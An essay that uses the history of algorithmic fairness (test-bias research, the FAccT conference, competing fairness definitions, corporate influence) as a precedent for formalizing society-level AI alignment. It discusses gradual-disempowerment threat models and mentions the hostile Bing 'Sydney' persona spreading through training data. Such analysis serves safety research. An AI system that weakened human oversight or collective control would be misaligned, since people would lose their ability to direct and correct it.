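# Algorithmic Fairness as a Precedent for Society-Level AI Alignment

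## The question and the concepts it needs

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to make that treatment fairer. It took shape between about 2011 and 2020, when researchers formalized versions of a goal that judges, philosophers and legislators had argued over for generations. "Formalization" here means stating a goal precisely enough to measure it, prove theorems about it and build it into software.

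Some researchers now hope to do the same for keeping people collectively in control of a society that relies on AI, a goal that is at least as vague. Collective control means people's joint ability to set the direction of their society and to change it later. Fairness is the natural precedent, and it raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a diffuse social goal can become a technical research field, and the second is whether that field serves the goal. These questions can have different answers, because a research community can produce definitions and theorems for years without any effect that the people it meant to help would notice.

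Answering either question requires some statistical terms and a fairly close look at the arguments that people could lose control of their society.

### From a score to a decision

A Carnegie Mellon University lecture uses the example of Archie, a defendant awaiting trial. The court wants to know whether the police will arrest him again if it releases him. People with Archie's recorded features have some true probability of rearrest, *p*, which nobody knows. A statistical model estimates *p* from those features, and that estimate is the risk score. The court needs a yes or a no, so somebody has to pick a threshold, and the tool flags everyone whose score is above it.

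The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble does harm *a*, and releasing someone whom the police then rearrest does harm *b*, then detaining a person with risk *p* has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and releasing that person has an expected harm of *pb*. Detention does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, a common default according to the textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*. If a wrongful detention is three times as bad as a wrongful release, the threshold rises to 0.75. So even with a perfect score, somebody still has to make a value judgement. Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor (2022) therefore separate three stages: computing the score, classifying the person, and deciding what to do based on the classification.

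Suppose a court releases all 1,000 defendants in a group, and the police later rearrest 300 of them. The base rate, meaning the share of the group that has the outcome, is 30%. The tool had flagged 350 people, including 200 of the 300 whom the police rearrested and 150 of the other 700. The 200 are true positives, and the true positive rate is 200/300, or about 67%. The 150 are false positives, and the false positive rate is 150/700, or about 21%. A lower threshold would flag more of the 300 and usually more of the 700.

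University at Buffalo's *Fairness and Algorithms* introduces these rates purely as notions of accuracy. They bear on fairness when someone computes them separately for protected groups, which are groups defined by a trait, such as race or gender, that law or ethics rules out as a ground for worse treatment. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Dalhousie University's *Algorithmic bias & fairness frames* reports that it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. Whether that makes a tool unfair depends on which of several competing definitions of fairness one adopts.

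Base rates cause much of the trouble. Lagioia and colleagues built SAPMOC I, a simplified imitation of COMPAS, to show that a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still fail some standards of equal treatment because the groups' base rates differ. A base rate of arrests also depends on both what people do and where the police patrol. *People-Based ML Models* describes a feedback loop that can follow, in which over-policing produces more reported crime, which brings more patrols, which report more crime.

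### Two things "alignment" can mean

Much technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its user or operator wants. Society-level alignment is the degree to which the combined system of AIs, institutions and markets stays responsive to people's interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment at both levels as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. It leaves open whether a society that is aligned in this sense is also just.

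Success at the first level does not guarantee success at the second. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, gave an example in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Viewers of clickbait often regret watching it. The producers know what they are making, but longer educational videos get fewer views. Even if every producer had an AI that faithfully followed instructions, the market would still pay for clicks.

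Control over AI systems and control over society can also differ in other ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any say in civilization's future, after handing over decisions in steps that each looked reasonable. If that is possible, rising living standards are poor evidence that people still have control.

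### Why institutions might stop serving people

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces human participation step by step. It can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures currently give people a fair amount of what they want, and ask what keeps it that way. People partly do so deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But the paper attributes much of it to society's dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Economies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and traditions need people to carry them on. The paper calls the alignment that comes from this dependence implicit alignment.

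The economy depends on people both as consumers, whose spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and as workers, whose pay has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People earn because firms need their work, and firms make what people want because people have earnings to spend. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and firms devote a shrinking share of production to what workers would buy. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a competitor that drops it. In the milder version, people live well on dividends or public payments but have less and less part in economic decisions. In the harsher version, they cannot outbid AI-run businesses for land and energy.

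States have had to treat citizens tolerably because they needed citizens' taxes, compliance and service in the army and police. Human officers can also refuse an order. An automated security force removes that check, and it could put down a protest before the protest had any effect. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens, tend to be less answerable to them. This is close to a natural experiment, but it covers only part of the claim, since oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

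The cultural strand is the most unusual. Ideas and customs have always needed human hosts, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit weakens once AI systems produce culture and pass it among themselves. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring the persona out in a model from a different company. The paper acknowledges that the harm was small, but the case shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

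These systems cannot be counted on to keep one another in check. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Protecting their interests would then fall entirely to politics, just as politics came under the same pressure. Jan Kulveit, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, reports constantly meeting people who expect some other system to handle the problem: economists trust the state, people who think about the state trust culture and democracy, and so on in a circle. Influence in one system can also do harm in another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to win favourable policy and favourable attitudes.

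The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the overall case is even stronger than the paper makes it, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that the tie between taxation and representation matters much. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control, Mowshowitz replied that no single body was ever in charge, but that human preferences and decisions, weighted very unequally, did the most to shape what happened, and that people could eventually replace arrangements that failed them badly enough. Cowen's question is awkward for anyone who wants to formalize collective control, because that control has always been partial and unequal.

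The argument is a chain of claims about incentives, illustrated with historical examples. Institutions' current dependence on people is well documented, but claims about how institutions would behave without it are extrapolations.

### Would loyal AIs protect everyone?

Suppose intent alignment succeeds completely, and everyone has a highly capable AI that works for them. It could invest its owner's savings, bargain on their behalf and warn them that a policy would erode their rights. Why would anyone still end up powerless?

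Tom Davidson develops this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the human owners of capital, and that if AIs earned money themselves, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them of what was coming, and they are few enough to strike a deal. He therefore expects that, without misalignment, power would concentrate among a small number of people. He guesses that scenarios in which *everyone* loses power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He describes the piece as rough notes written after a couple of days' thought.

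Kulveit answers by asking whom the AIs are aligned to. On the current path, the most capable systems come from powerful companies or governments, which decide whose wishes count. Imagining a superhuman assistant that serves you personally means assuming that individuals have already gained a great deal of power now held by bureaucracies and corporations. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that a government is unlikely to let citizens use AIs that could organize a really effective protest against it, so the public may get "hobbled civilian versions". He added that good advice does not solve coordination problems, since everyone can see a world war coming and still fail to stop it.

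The disagreement depends on a question that is at least partly empirical. In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, one of the paper's authors asks whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Rival states with superb AI diplomats might end an arms race, or the diplomats might find cleverer ways to make binding threats, and the commenter is not certain which. Duvenaud calls well-aligned personal AIs the biggest reason for hope.

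If a few dozen executives and officials ran the world, humans would still hold power, but most people would have lost collective control, the joint ability to set or revise their society's direction. Davidson's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that all of humanity would lose out, but it does much less to weaken the claim that society-level alignment is a separate problem from intent alignment.

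### The missing mechanism

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) raises a different objection, from sociology: gradual scenarios do not specify the social processes they rely on. Jedlička says that the feedback loops in these scenarios only make matters worse, and that their populations move towards catastrophe with little resistance. People in real societies interpret what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck over AI in 2023. Many of the workers under threat today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were. Jedlička also expects AI to develop differently under the European Union's labour protections than under the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy, which is hard to reconcile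 with the global loss of control that the scenarios describe.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether social systems restrain one another, and give reasons for doubting it. He also grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, so resistance might change how events unfold more than how they end. But he is right that the paper explains why pressure towards delegation exists without saying much about how strong it is compared with the opposition it would provoke.

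*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), from a few months earlier, did propose a mechanism. In its account, AI systems allocate public resources to whatever is most salient, human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, institutions delegate more, people become less able to judge and contest decisions, and the loss becomes irreversible. This is more specific, but it omits what Jedlička wanted to see, a point at which people notice and push back. Formalization should help with this kind of gap, because anyone who models both delegation and resistance has to specify when one outpaces the other.

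### Three tests for the precedent

Whether algorithmic fairness is an encouraging example depends on what counts as success, so the rest of the discussion uses the same three tests to evaluate it.

1. **Did a field form?** Signs of one include shared definitions, regular conferences, common software, and researchers who build on each other's results.
2. **Did the formalism reveal something not known before?** A proof that two reasonable-sounding demands cannot both hold would count. An old complaint rewritten in symbols would not.
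3. **Did outcomes for people improve?** The relevant evidence is what happened to defendants, borrowers or patients after an institution adopted a fairness measure, compared with what would have happened otherwise.

Doing well on one test is little evidence of doing well on the others. A conference can draw a crowd without producing any discoveries, and a correct theorem may not change what any court or bank does. The third test is much harder to apply to collective control than to fairness. To study fairness, a researcher can compare a court that uses a risk tool with one that does not, or the same court before and after adopting it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loss of collective control would be worldwide and permanent, researchers will have no unaffected society for comparison, and evidence about the final outcome would arrive too late to use.

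## The historical record: how fairness became a technical field

Psychologists who studied school and job tests wrote fairness down as equations between 1966 and 1976, before computer scientists did. They arrived at several of the definitions that machine-learning researchers use today, proved that some of them conflict, and then mostly stopped working on the problem. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) reconstructed this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* as a warning to their own field. The earlier work is also the closest thing to a second case to compare with algorithmic fairness. Any explanation of why algorithmic fairness grew must also account for why this work, which began in much the same way, faded.

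### Test fairness, 1966–1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money, including universities. People immediately asked whether admissions and hiring tests broke the new law. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition of test bias. She fit a single line to predict college grades from test scores for all students together. By her definition, the test is biased with respect to a group if the predictions for that group are consistently too high or too low.

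Cleary then compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported schools. She worked out which students were Black from admissions records, a list from the NAACP and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias, but later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this could mean the grades were more biased than the test.

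Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this approach accepts the grades without question. He also thought that fairness depends on how a college uses scores, not on the test itself. His rule was that a college should select people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 60 applicants from one group would succeed and the college admits 30 people from that group, it should admit 10 from a group in which 20 would succeed. A test that passes Cleary's check can still lead to selections that break this rule. When a test is imperfect and one prediction line fits both groups, the groups differ more in their scores than in their later performance, so a single cutoff gives the lower-scoring group too few places under Thorndike's rule.

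Richard Darlington made the conflict precise in the same year by restating the definitions as correlations. Here *A* is group membership, *R* is the test score, *Y* is later performance, and ρ is the correlation between two of them. Each definition then sets how strongly group membership may correlate with the score. The right-hand column gives that correlation when group membership correlates with performance at 0.2 and the test score correlates with performance at 0.5.

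| Criterion | Permitted correlation between group and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: one prediction line fits everyone | ρ(*A*,*Y*) ÷ ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike: places in proportion to successes | ρ(*A*,*Y*) | 0.2 |
| Darlington's third: group has no link to the score beyond performance | ρ(*A*,*Y*) × ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.1 |
| No correlation at all | 0 | 0 |

Four reasonable-sounding ideas give four different answers for the same test. When a test predicts performance less accurately, Cleary's criterion allows a larger gap between groups, while Darlington's third criterion requires a smaller one. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in performance. Thorndike's value lies between the other two, but Darlington doubted that this solved the problem, since a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

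Nancy Cole proposed another definition in 1973. She argued that the true positive rate should be the same in every group, so that people who would succeed have an equal chance of selection. Robert Linn described, but did not advocate, a rule that the same share of selected people should succeed in each group. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* gave a whole issue to the subject. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. Machine-learning researchers reinvented this requirement 40 years later and called it "equalized odds".

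### Why the testing research stopped

After that issue, work on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped. Researchers had too many definitions and no mathematical way to choose between them. Linn warned in 1976 that the models contained hidden value judgements that somebody needed to address openly. Petersen and Novick thought the group-parity rules could end up approving the discrimination they were supposed to fix. They wanted institutions to maximize expected utility instead, placing an explicit value on reducing disadvantage. Darlington had already suggested something similar, asking decision-makers how much predictive accuracy they would give up for a more diverse intake.

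In a 2001 article, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of the period "ultimately disappointing". Nobody had found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test is fair. The public mostly worried about people misusing test scores, and the profession had generally not acted strongly against misuse.

Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that the research died out as it moved away from the practical needs of law and politics and towards a search for one unambiguous definition of fairness. That is plausible, but politics changed too. In the 1980s opponents of group-based policies talked about "reverse discrimination", and neither Congress nor the courts said clearly how to balance social justice against the treatment of individuals. We cannot tell from one historical sequence how much of the decline came from the search for a definition and how much from the political change.

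One of two practices that outlasted the research is differential item functioning, a check on individual test questions that Janice Scheuneman introduced in 1979. It flags a question if people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Test designers still use it, probably because it requires much less than a definition of fairness. They can compare answers to a question with total scores on their own test, then fix or drop the question.

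The other was "race-norming". In 1981, five years after the research had stopped, the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each job applicant only against people of the same ethnic group. The practice was highly controversial by the middle of the decade, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

### From data mining to a conference

The machine-learning field began separately, and at first in Europe. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) took their idea of discrimination from civil rights law and applied it to the rules that software extracts from databases, such as rules for approving or refusing credit. They showed that deleting sensitive attributes such as race is not enough to prevent discrimination, because if a lender knows who lives where, a rule about neighbourhoods can have the same effect as a rule about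 race. They formalised this version of redlining, the practice of denying services to whole districts, and tested their results on a German credit dataset.

In April 2011 Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors posted *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which requires, roughly, that a system treat similar people similarly. That October Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues (2011), in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, set out a research agenda that data miners and legal scholars could share. Few people had heard of this work. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist, left her job in 2011 to study the harms of big data models. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled that as far as she knew these questions had been on nobody's agenda. She was wrong, as the 2011 papers show, but there was not yet a community that a newcomer could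 find.

O'Neil was writing about the workshop that changed this, held on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. At the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas (2014) brought together people worried about automated decisions in hiring, healthcare, education and policing. Their announcement cited a White House report from earlier that year that warned big data could do harm beyond the loss of privacy. Industry was also involved early, and Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) publicized a talk on the subject that Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, had given at the same NIPS.

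Interest in algorithmic fairness grew rapidly in 2016. ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, the tool's developer replied, and within months academics had joined the dispute with theorems and reanalyses. O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction* the same year. At NIPS 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro presented a criterion they called equality of opportunity, which Hutchinson and Mitchell later recognized as Cole's definition from 1973. *Fair machine learning techniques and the problem of transparency* (2017), a note from the British doctoral training centre Horizon CDT, reported that law and ethics had been an important topic at the conference and singled out the equality of opportunity paper.

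Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth wrote in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that "a trickle of papers" a year had become a major subfield after two years of explosive interest, but that the field's understanding of its basic questions, including what fairness should mean, was still in its infancy. Their review grew out of a meeting of about 50 experts in March 2018. It is the best description of the field's growth in these years, since nobody seems to have published a reliable annual count of fairness papers.

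By then the field had its own conference, FAT\* (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), which first met in 2018 at New York University's law school. The asterisk is a computing wildcard, signaling that the conference covered more than the specialized workshops it had grown out of. According to *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, an attendee's account, many of the committee chairs were law professors. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, began publishing the proceedings in 2019, and that year's volume included Hutchinson and Mitchell's history. ACM FAT\*'s *2020 program* (2020) included sessions called CRAFT, for critiques and workshops, alongside the research papers. The conference is now called FAccT.

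In the conference's first year, Facebook and IBM each announced software for finding bias. Facebook announced Fairness Flow in May 2018, and IBM followed in September with AI Fairness 360, which checks both datasets and models. In March 2019, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation announced a joint $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

By the first of the three tests, a field had formed within about ten years of the Pisa paper, and it has lasted longer than the testing research did. Researchers still publish new formal results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper on the limits of fairness criteria, cites Dwork's 2011 work and the history of the testing episode, so this time at least some researchers know about their predecessors.

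### Who joined, and what they worked on

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified all 224 of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full-length, by topic, method and discipline. Fairness came up in 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17% (a paper could fall into several categories). About 61% of the papers were broadly science and engineering, 30% were humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% were law.

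The fairness papers mostly dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and few were about whether a procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards and contained little about regulation. But the mix was changing, as work on accountability and work from law, ethics and social science grew every year.

Researchers also kept using the same data. Laufer and colleagues identified 75 papers that used an existing dataset. Fourteen of them used a US census extract for predicting income, 13 used the COMPAS data, and eight used the German credit data that the Pisa group had used in 2008. Only 23 papers in the whole collection had original empirical data. Shared datasets help a field grow because anyone can compare a new method with older ones without having to get data from a court or a bank. But researchers who rely on them can have productive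 careers in fairness without learning what happened to the people in the data.

The field's growth is therefore little evidence of whether it met the third test, improving outcomes for people. Laufer and colleagues did not try to trace deployments, but they did survey people in the field. The 60 who answered rated algorithm development highly for intellectual merit but much lower for its effect on the world. They were only 6.5% of the 918 people contacted, and two-thirds of those who described their politics called themselves liberal while none chose conservative, so the survey is a weak guide even to opinion. Still, the lower ratings probably did not come from the field's harshest critics, since the respondents had volunteered to fill in a questionnaire about their own conference.

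In *CounterFAccTual*, Gansky and McDonald (2022) offer a reason why good research might not have helped much. They argue that most of the field's proposals apply while engineers are designing a system, but the harm or benefit depends on what happens once an institution uses it. Documentation that would help someone prove mistreatment is of little use if that person never learns which system made the decision or has no affordable way to challenge it. Their essay doesn't measure outcomes and could be wrong about particular cases, but it draws attention to how institutions use these systems, which a history of publications leaves out.

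### Why fairness and not some other harm

Automated decisions can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with differences between groups. A hiring tool may not predict job performance. A welfare agency may wrongly accuse someone of fraud and give them no way to appeal. And some people think a state should not lock anyone up for crimes they might commit, even if it treats all groups alike. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks why discrimination still became the main complaint, and why such different people stayed united around it.

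Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, then became disillusioned and moved on to other subjects. He describes the fairness movement as an advocacy coalition, a political science term for a group held together more by shared beliefs than by material interests. Civil rights groups, lawyers, journalists, computer scientists and progressive legislators all agreed that technology should serve justice and not just profit. Narayanan thinks fairness in particular attracted each of them for different reasons.

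Computer scientists and statisticians liked working on fairness because it gave them a clean mathematical problem that they could solve without studying the court or company that used the algorithm. Legal scholars liked it because discrimination law already existed, and nobody knew quite how to apply it to automated systems. Companies had to care because the same law exposed them to lawsuits. Journalists could count on readers to see why a racial disparity was wrong without a long explanation, whereas a missing right of appeal is harder to get angry about. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS persuaded much of the public while academics disagreed about whether unequal error rates matter.

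Another reason, for civil rights groups and scholars of inequality, was that algorithms brought new attention to old problems. Bias is easier to measure in one centralized system than in the scattered judgements of thousands of loan officers, and the claim that an algorithm was biased was more newsworthy than the familiar claim that lending was. Coverage created demand for more investigations, which produced more coverage. Narayanan thinks this loop helps explain how the idea went from fringe to near-consensus within a few years.

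He also describes fairness as a back door for values. Americans have argued about redistribution for generations with little progress, and a technical standard seemed to offer a way around the argument. Narayanan calls this a mirage, since somebody still has to decide how far to correct for an unequal society. Solon Barocas, who had co-organized the 2014 workshop, warned in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Race-norming is a fairly exact precedent for what he warned about.

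The last reason is that companies found fairness less threatening than demands for deeper reform. They adopted the movement's language, renamed the movement "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", and reduced it to vague principles and technical adjustments they could make themselves.

This is an insider's explanation after the fact, when it is easy to find reasons for a success. The testing episode provides a partial check. Test researchers around 1970 also had tractable mathematics, a new civil rights law and strong public feeling. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969, and the NAACP made a similar demand in 1974. Yet the research lasted only about a decade. These three attractions may be enough to start a field, but they do not seem enough to sustain it.

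The differences the second time are harder to establish. Automated decisions had spread into far more areas of life than tests had, so there was always a new product to investigate. Data was easier to get, at least compared with Cleary's search through class photographs. Large technology companies were also willing to pay for the work, and the most serious criticism of the field's origins concerns this funding.

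### The charge of corporate influence

Narayanan describes companies co-opting an existing movement. Rodrigo Ochigame goes further in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), describing the promotion of "ethical AI" as a lobbying strategy. Ochigame argues that governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require inexpensive technical adjustments, or restrict and ban it. Companies can accept the first two. Research on how to make facial recognition unbiased supports the second option and draws attention away from restrictions and bans, which several US cities had just chosen.

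Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The article contains three main kinds of evidence, the first of which concerns funding. Ito helped direct a $27 million fund for AI ethics, whose first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. The fund supported the creation of the FAT\* conference, and Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored it.

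Dwork was at Microsoft when she wrote the 2011 paper. She told Ochigame in a 2017 interview that discriminatory advertising had long worried her personally, but also that Microsoft managers had encouraged the research. The company was building an advertising system and saw commercial value in a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame accepts that Dwork's own intentions were honest.

The most direct evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, a body that five large technology companies founded in 2016. In 2018 it drafted advice to California about a bill that would expand the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and colleagues at the Media Lab had concluded that courts should not use such scores at all, but the draft listed minimum requirements for using them responsibly. Ito wrote privately that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say".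 After objections, the final version added that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention.

All this is good evidence that companies paid for much of the field and had a motive to steer it, but not that they created it. The 2008 paper came from Pisa, and the first workshop took place three years before Ito's fund began to finance projects. Ochigame concedes that earlier papers existed and that some of the later research is useful. The Partnership's founders also had little to gain directly in the California case, since none of the big ones sold pretrial risk tools. The article is also one participant's account, and Ochigame had volunteered with a group that campaigns to abolish prisons.

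In an older case, an industry's definition of fairness does seem to have headed off regulation. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how American civil rights and feminist activists in the 1970s called it discriminatory for insurers to set prices by risk group. The insurers responded by advertising "actuarial fairness", the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. By the early 1980s they had defeated a federal bill to stop them from charging men and women differently. Actuarial fairness equated fairness with accurate prediction. Algorithmic fairness researchers usually treat the two as separate and often competing goals, as Ochigame acknowledges, so a company's most profitable model can at least count as unfair under their definitions.

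In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) looked for corporate influence in the conference itself. DeepMind, Microsoft and Twitter were among the sponsors in both 2019 and 2021, along with charitable foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. At least nine members of the steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation, and nobody on the smaller executive committee came primarily from a civil rights or activist group.

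Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants with game-like tests. Pymetrics funded the university researchers and set the scope of the audit, and four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit tested the software against a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, and found that it complied. The company then advertised its product as "independently audited". The lead researcher, Christo Wilson, was on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper.

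The audit paper had disclosed its funding and the limits on its scope. Young and colleagues object to what the audit left out, such as who gets to define fairness in hiring, and to the authority that an academic conference lent to the result. They do not claim that the numbers were wrong. Narayanan notes that, as far as he knows, hiring-software vendors have never let independent auditors test whether their products predict anything useful. A company can therefore pass a fairness audit with a tool that picks people more or less at random.

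One paper cannot show how common this is. Sponsorship has also not kept criticism out of the conference, which published this attack on itself, and Hutchinson and Mitchell both worked at Google when they wrote their warning about the field's future. The evidence on industry funding is better in medicine, where researchers have compared large numbers of clinical trials and found that company-funded ones more often favour the sponsor's product. Young and colleagues cite that work but have no equivalent count for fairness research. FAccT began attaching more detailed funding disclosures to individual papers in 2022, which should make such a count easier.

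## The competing definitions of fairness

The Pymetrics audit compared how often applicants from each group passed. An auditor who compared how often *good* applicants passed, or how well the chosen ones later performed, would have used a different definition of fairness and could have reached a different verdict. Most of the definitions are short formulas that a programmer can check in a few lines of code. But each also requires something that mathematics cannot provide, such as reliable data about people's later behaviour or a judgement about which people are alike.

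### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a company uses a model to decide whom to hire from 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, 500 applicants would do the job well, and in group B, 200 would. The model selects 500 people from A, including 300 of the good applicants, and 200 from B, including 120 of the good ones.

| Definition | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
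|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good applicants selected | 60% | 60% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Share of good applicants selected, and share of weak applicants selected | 60% and 40% | 60% and 10% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected people who do well | 60% | 60% | Holds |

Group A's 40% is 200 of its 500 weak applicants, and group B's 10% is 80 of its 800. All the figures describe the same 2,000 people and the same decisions, so collecting more data about these applicants would not settle whether the model is fair.

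In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Y* = 1 means the person would do well, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the model selects them. P(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* among people for whom *B* is true.

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B).

The four-fifths rule, which the Pymetrics audit used, is a looser version. Here the lower selection rate is only two-fifths of the higher one. If the company kept its 500 hires from A, it would need at least 400 from B to pass, twice the number of people in B who would do the job well. It could also pass by cutting its hires from A to 250.

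Demographic parity requires less outside input than any other definition here. Somebody has to decide which groups to compare and record who belongs to them, but nobody has to know who would have done well. That is an advantage if, for example, the company's performance ratings come from prejudiced managers.

The main weakness of demographic parity is that it requires equal selection rates without checking who is selected. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a company could choose carefully from one group and carelessly from the other and still pass. This can happen without ill will if the company has little data on the second group. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes a worse case, in which an organization deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify not choosing that group in future.

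A model that predicted perfectly would also fail demographic parity, since it would select 500 people from A and 200 from B. Hardt and his co-authors count this against the definition. I am less sure that it is a flaw in general, because that depends on why the groups differ. If B's applicants had worse schools, a reformer might want equal selection rates.

 Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks demographic parity suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

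### Equal error rates

Hardt and his co-authors proposed two criteria that take people's actual outcomes into account. Equal opportunity, which Nancy Cole had suggested for tests in 1973, requires equal true positive rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = B).

Equalized odds requires this and also the same equation with *Y* = 0, which makes the false positive rates equal. A perfect predictor satisfies both.

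How much the difference between them matters depends on what happens to the people selected. In the hiring example, weak applicants from A are four times as likely to get a job as weak applicants from B, which may not strike many people as a serious injustice. If the model were flagging defendants for detention at the same rates, harmless people in A would be four times as likely to go to jail as harmless people in B.

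Hardt and colleagues estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Their imaginary lender makes money on anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. With a single cutoff for all races, it earns 99.3% of the maximum profit. It earns 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender because the scores predict default less accurately for some races, and the lender has to be as inaccurate about every group as it is about the one it predicts worst. It also has to decide by lottery whether to lend to some borrowers with middling scores. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, since the lender bears the cost of poor prediction instead of the borrowers, and the lender can pay for better data. They calculated these results from old scores, and no lender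 had adopted the rules.

Both criteria need a trustworthy outcome label, or record of who actually did well, repaid or reoffended. Hardt and colleagues warn that this record may be unreliable or biased, as when arrests stand in for crimes. The record is also often incomplete. The hiring company can check predictive parity because it can see that 60% of its recruits from each group do well. But it can't check equal opportunity without guessing, because it never finds out that it turned away 200 good applicants from A and 80 from B.

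*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem, called "selective labels", in lending and bail. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. A court that detains everyone the model flags is worse off than the hiring company, because it can't learn how many of those people would have stayed out of trouble. It therefore can't check predictive parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds without guessing.

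### What a prediction means in each group

Predictive parity requires that selection be equally good evidence about people in both groups:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B).

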